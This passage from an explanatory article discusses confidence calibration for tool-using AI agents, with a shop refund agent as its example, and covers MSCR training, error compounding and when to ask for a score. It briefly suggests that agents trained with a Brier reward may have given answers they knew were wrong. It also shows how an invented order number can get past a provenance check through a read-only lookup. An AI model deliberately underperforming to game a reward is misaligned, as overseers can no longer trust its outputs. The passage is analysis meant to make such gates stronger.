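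|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.70 |
| Brier | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.98 |
| Brier penalty × 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.74 |
| MSCR | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.76 |

The Brier reward produced excellent confidence scores but far fewer right answers, lowering accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. This drop and the near-perfect AUROC are consistent with the agents giving answers they could tell were wrong, but don't prove it. Damani and colleagues' result shows that the reward doesn't always have this effect.

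MSCR reduced calibration error by 23% to 68% across the nine combinations, while accuracy changed by −0.7 to +8.2 percentage points. A simple correction to the scores after training helped much less, but it used a fixed setting instead of one fitted to past outcomes. A fitted correction might have closed much of the gap in calibration, though it could not have produced the higher AUROC.

Calibration error after MSCR training is still large for a gate. It was between 0.27 and 0.33 on HotpotQA, and a coding agent trained the same way had an error of 0.57 on AIME 2024. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

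MSCR also trains confidence in the final answer, not in each call. A shop's agent could learn to accurately report 60% confidence that it handled a request correctly, but only after it had issued the refund. Training a score for `refund_order` itself would require a label for each proposed call, and the study did not test this approach.

### How an invented argument becomes evidence

Suppose the shop adds a read-only tool, `get_order(order_id)`, and the agent calls it with the invented number A-10482. The number happens to match one of the customer's older orders, so the tool returns the record of a $59 teapot. When the agent then writes `refund_order(order_id="A-10482", amount=59.00)`, both values appear in a real record.

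The refund now passes the ownership check and has a source for every argument. Its token probabilities will probably be high too, because the agent only copies the values. The unsupported value was in the lookup, and ProvenanceGuard, for example, doesn't check read-only tools. The shop could close this gap by also requiring a source for identifiers in lookups, which ordinary code can check with a text search.

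Agents often fail to notice such mistakes. Gurram altered one argument in the agent's first call after the agent had written it, so an agent that asked for London's weather and received Manchester's had a chance to spot the mismatch. The change turned 286 correct results into wrong ones, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

Coding agents have an easier task because a missing file or function usually raises an error. Even so, *StateMirror* (2026) reports that the agents never retried in 30.3% of episodes involving hallucinated calls. When they did recover, they took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

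Earlier mistakes can also lead to new ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A manual review found signs of it in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a step was a mistake. In *FutureSim* (2026), forecasting agents treated their own earlier notes as fact and then made overconfident predictions. A shop should therefore not accept an agent's notes as evidence for an order number.

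### How errors compound

If a task needs 20 calls and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

With 50 calls, it falls to 36%. To get every call right in 95% of 20-call tasks, the agent would need to be right on about 99.7% of calls.

Mistakes are rarely independent, though. An agent that misidentifies the customer may get every later call wrong for the same reason. For two calls, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both are right as:

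P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the two calls, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If each call is right 98% of the time, the chance that both are right is 96% when ρ is 0 and 98% when ρ is 1. Over 20 such calls, the chance of no mistakes can range from 60%, if no task contains more than one mistake, to 98%, if all the mistakes fall in the same few tasks.

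Developers should also check which calls their accuracy figure covers. If each figure is the accuracy of a call when all earlier calls were right, multiplying them gives the exact chance that every call is right, even if errors depend on each other. An average over all calls includes those that went wrong because of an earlier mistake, so multiplying it usually gives too low a result. When Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, multiplying the average accuracies predicted that the first 20 steps would all be correct in 49% of runs, but they were all correct in 62%.

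Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can produce a much larger error in the other direction. If an agent states 98% confidence in each of 20 independent calls but only 95% of its calls are right, the product is 67%, while the true chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Lin and colleagues saw this with chains of four questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

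If the agent detects and repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its chance of finishing a 20-call task correctly rises from 67% to 82%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance is 96%. The agent can easily redo a wrong lookup but may not be able to reverse a refund, so most of these repairs have to happen before it issues the refund.

On ALFWorld, after a first step that took them further from the goal, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B returned to their earlier distance from it in 60% and 63% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% and 8%. Some of those tasks were probably harder to begin with. The agents' average stated confidence in that first wrong step was about 85%, so it was little use as a warning.

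### Confidence in a step and in the whole task

A confidence score can refer to the next call or to the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) requires a score at every step but defines it as the chance that the whole task will succeed, because several different actions may be reasonable at a given step. A correct call to `find_orders` might therefore get a low score if the customer's request is ambiguous. A gate that treated the score as the chance that the call was correct would block a useful lookup.

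Lin and colleagues collected both kinds of score on ALFWorld, where each run could last up to 50 steps. The table shows average confidence minus the success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and what it rated | First ten steps | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, current step | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, whole task | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, current step | −0.11 | −0.13 |
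| Llama-3.1-8B, whole task | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Late in a run, both agents were underconfident about the current step and very overconfident about the whole task. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near step 50 were failing, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough. Llama's whole-task confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so it was usually higher in runs that failed. An average over all steps can hide this drift, because early underconfidence cancels some of the late overconfidence.

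A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. On the same 300 HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 compared with 0.125). Calibration can also worsen when a model isn't using tools. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 to 0.312 over eight steps of written reasoning without tool calls.

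#### When to ask for a whole-task score

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early in a run an agent's confidence can predict failure. Five open models answered difficult research questions using up to 80 searches and page visits. At the last step, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and the agents stated 77% confidence on average although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

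The researchers' explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence refers to a path they don't finish. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, 87% of runs included at least one such switch. Confidence scores from halfway through a run were more useful in command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Actions in these tasks change files and systems, which makes it harder to start again in another direction.

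Li and colleagues recommend restarting a research task when final confidence is low, which worked better than making the agent reconsider partway through. A shop can't restart a task after paying a refund. It could instead ask the agent for its confidence score after the lookups are finished and the refund is prepared, but before the refund runs, although the study didn't test this.

The wording of the question also affects calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it only 22% of the time, and that asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. A shop could similarly ask the model why the refund might be wrong before asking for a score. The study also found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than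 an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that estimates at the last step are best, so a shop should test both timings on its own cases.

Other methods calculate a score from the record of the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities from every step, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the hidden states of coding agents. A score that needs the finished run comes too late to block a refund. But if the shop holds payments for an hour, the score could help an employee decide which ones to review first.
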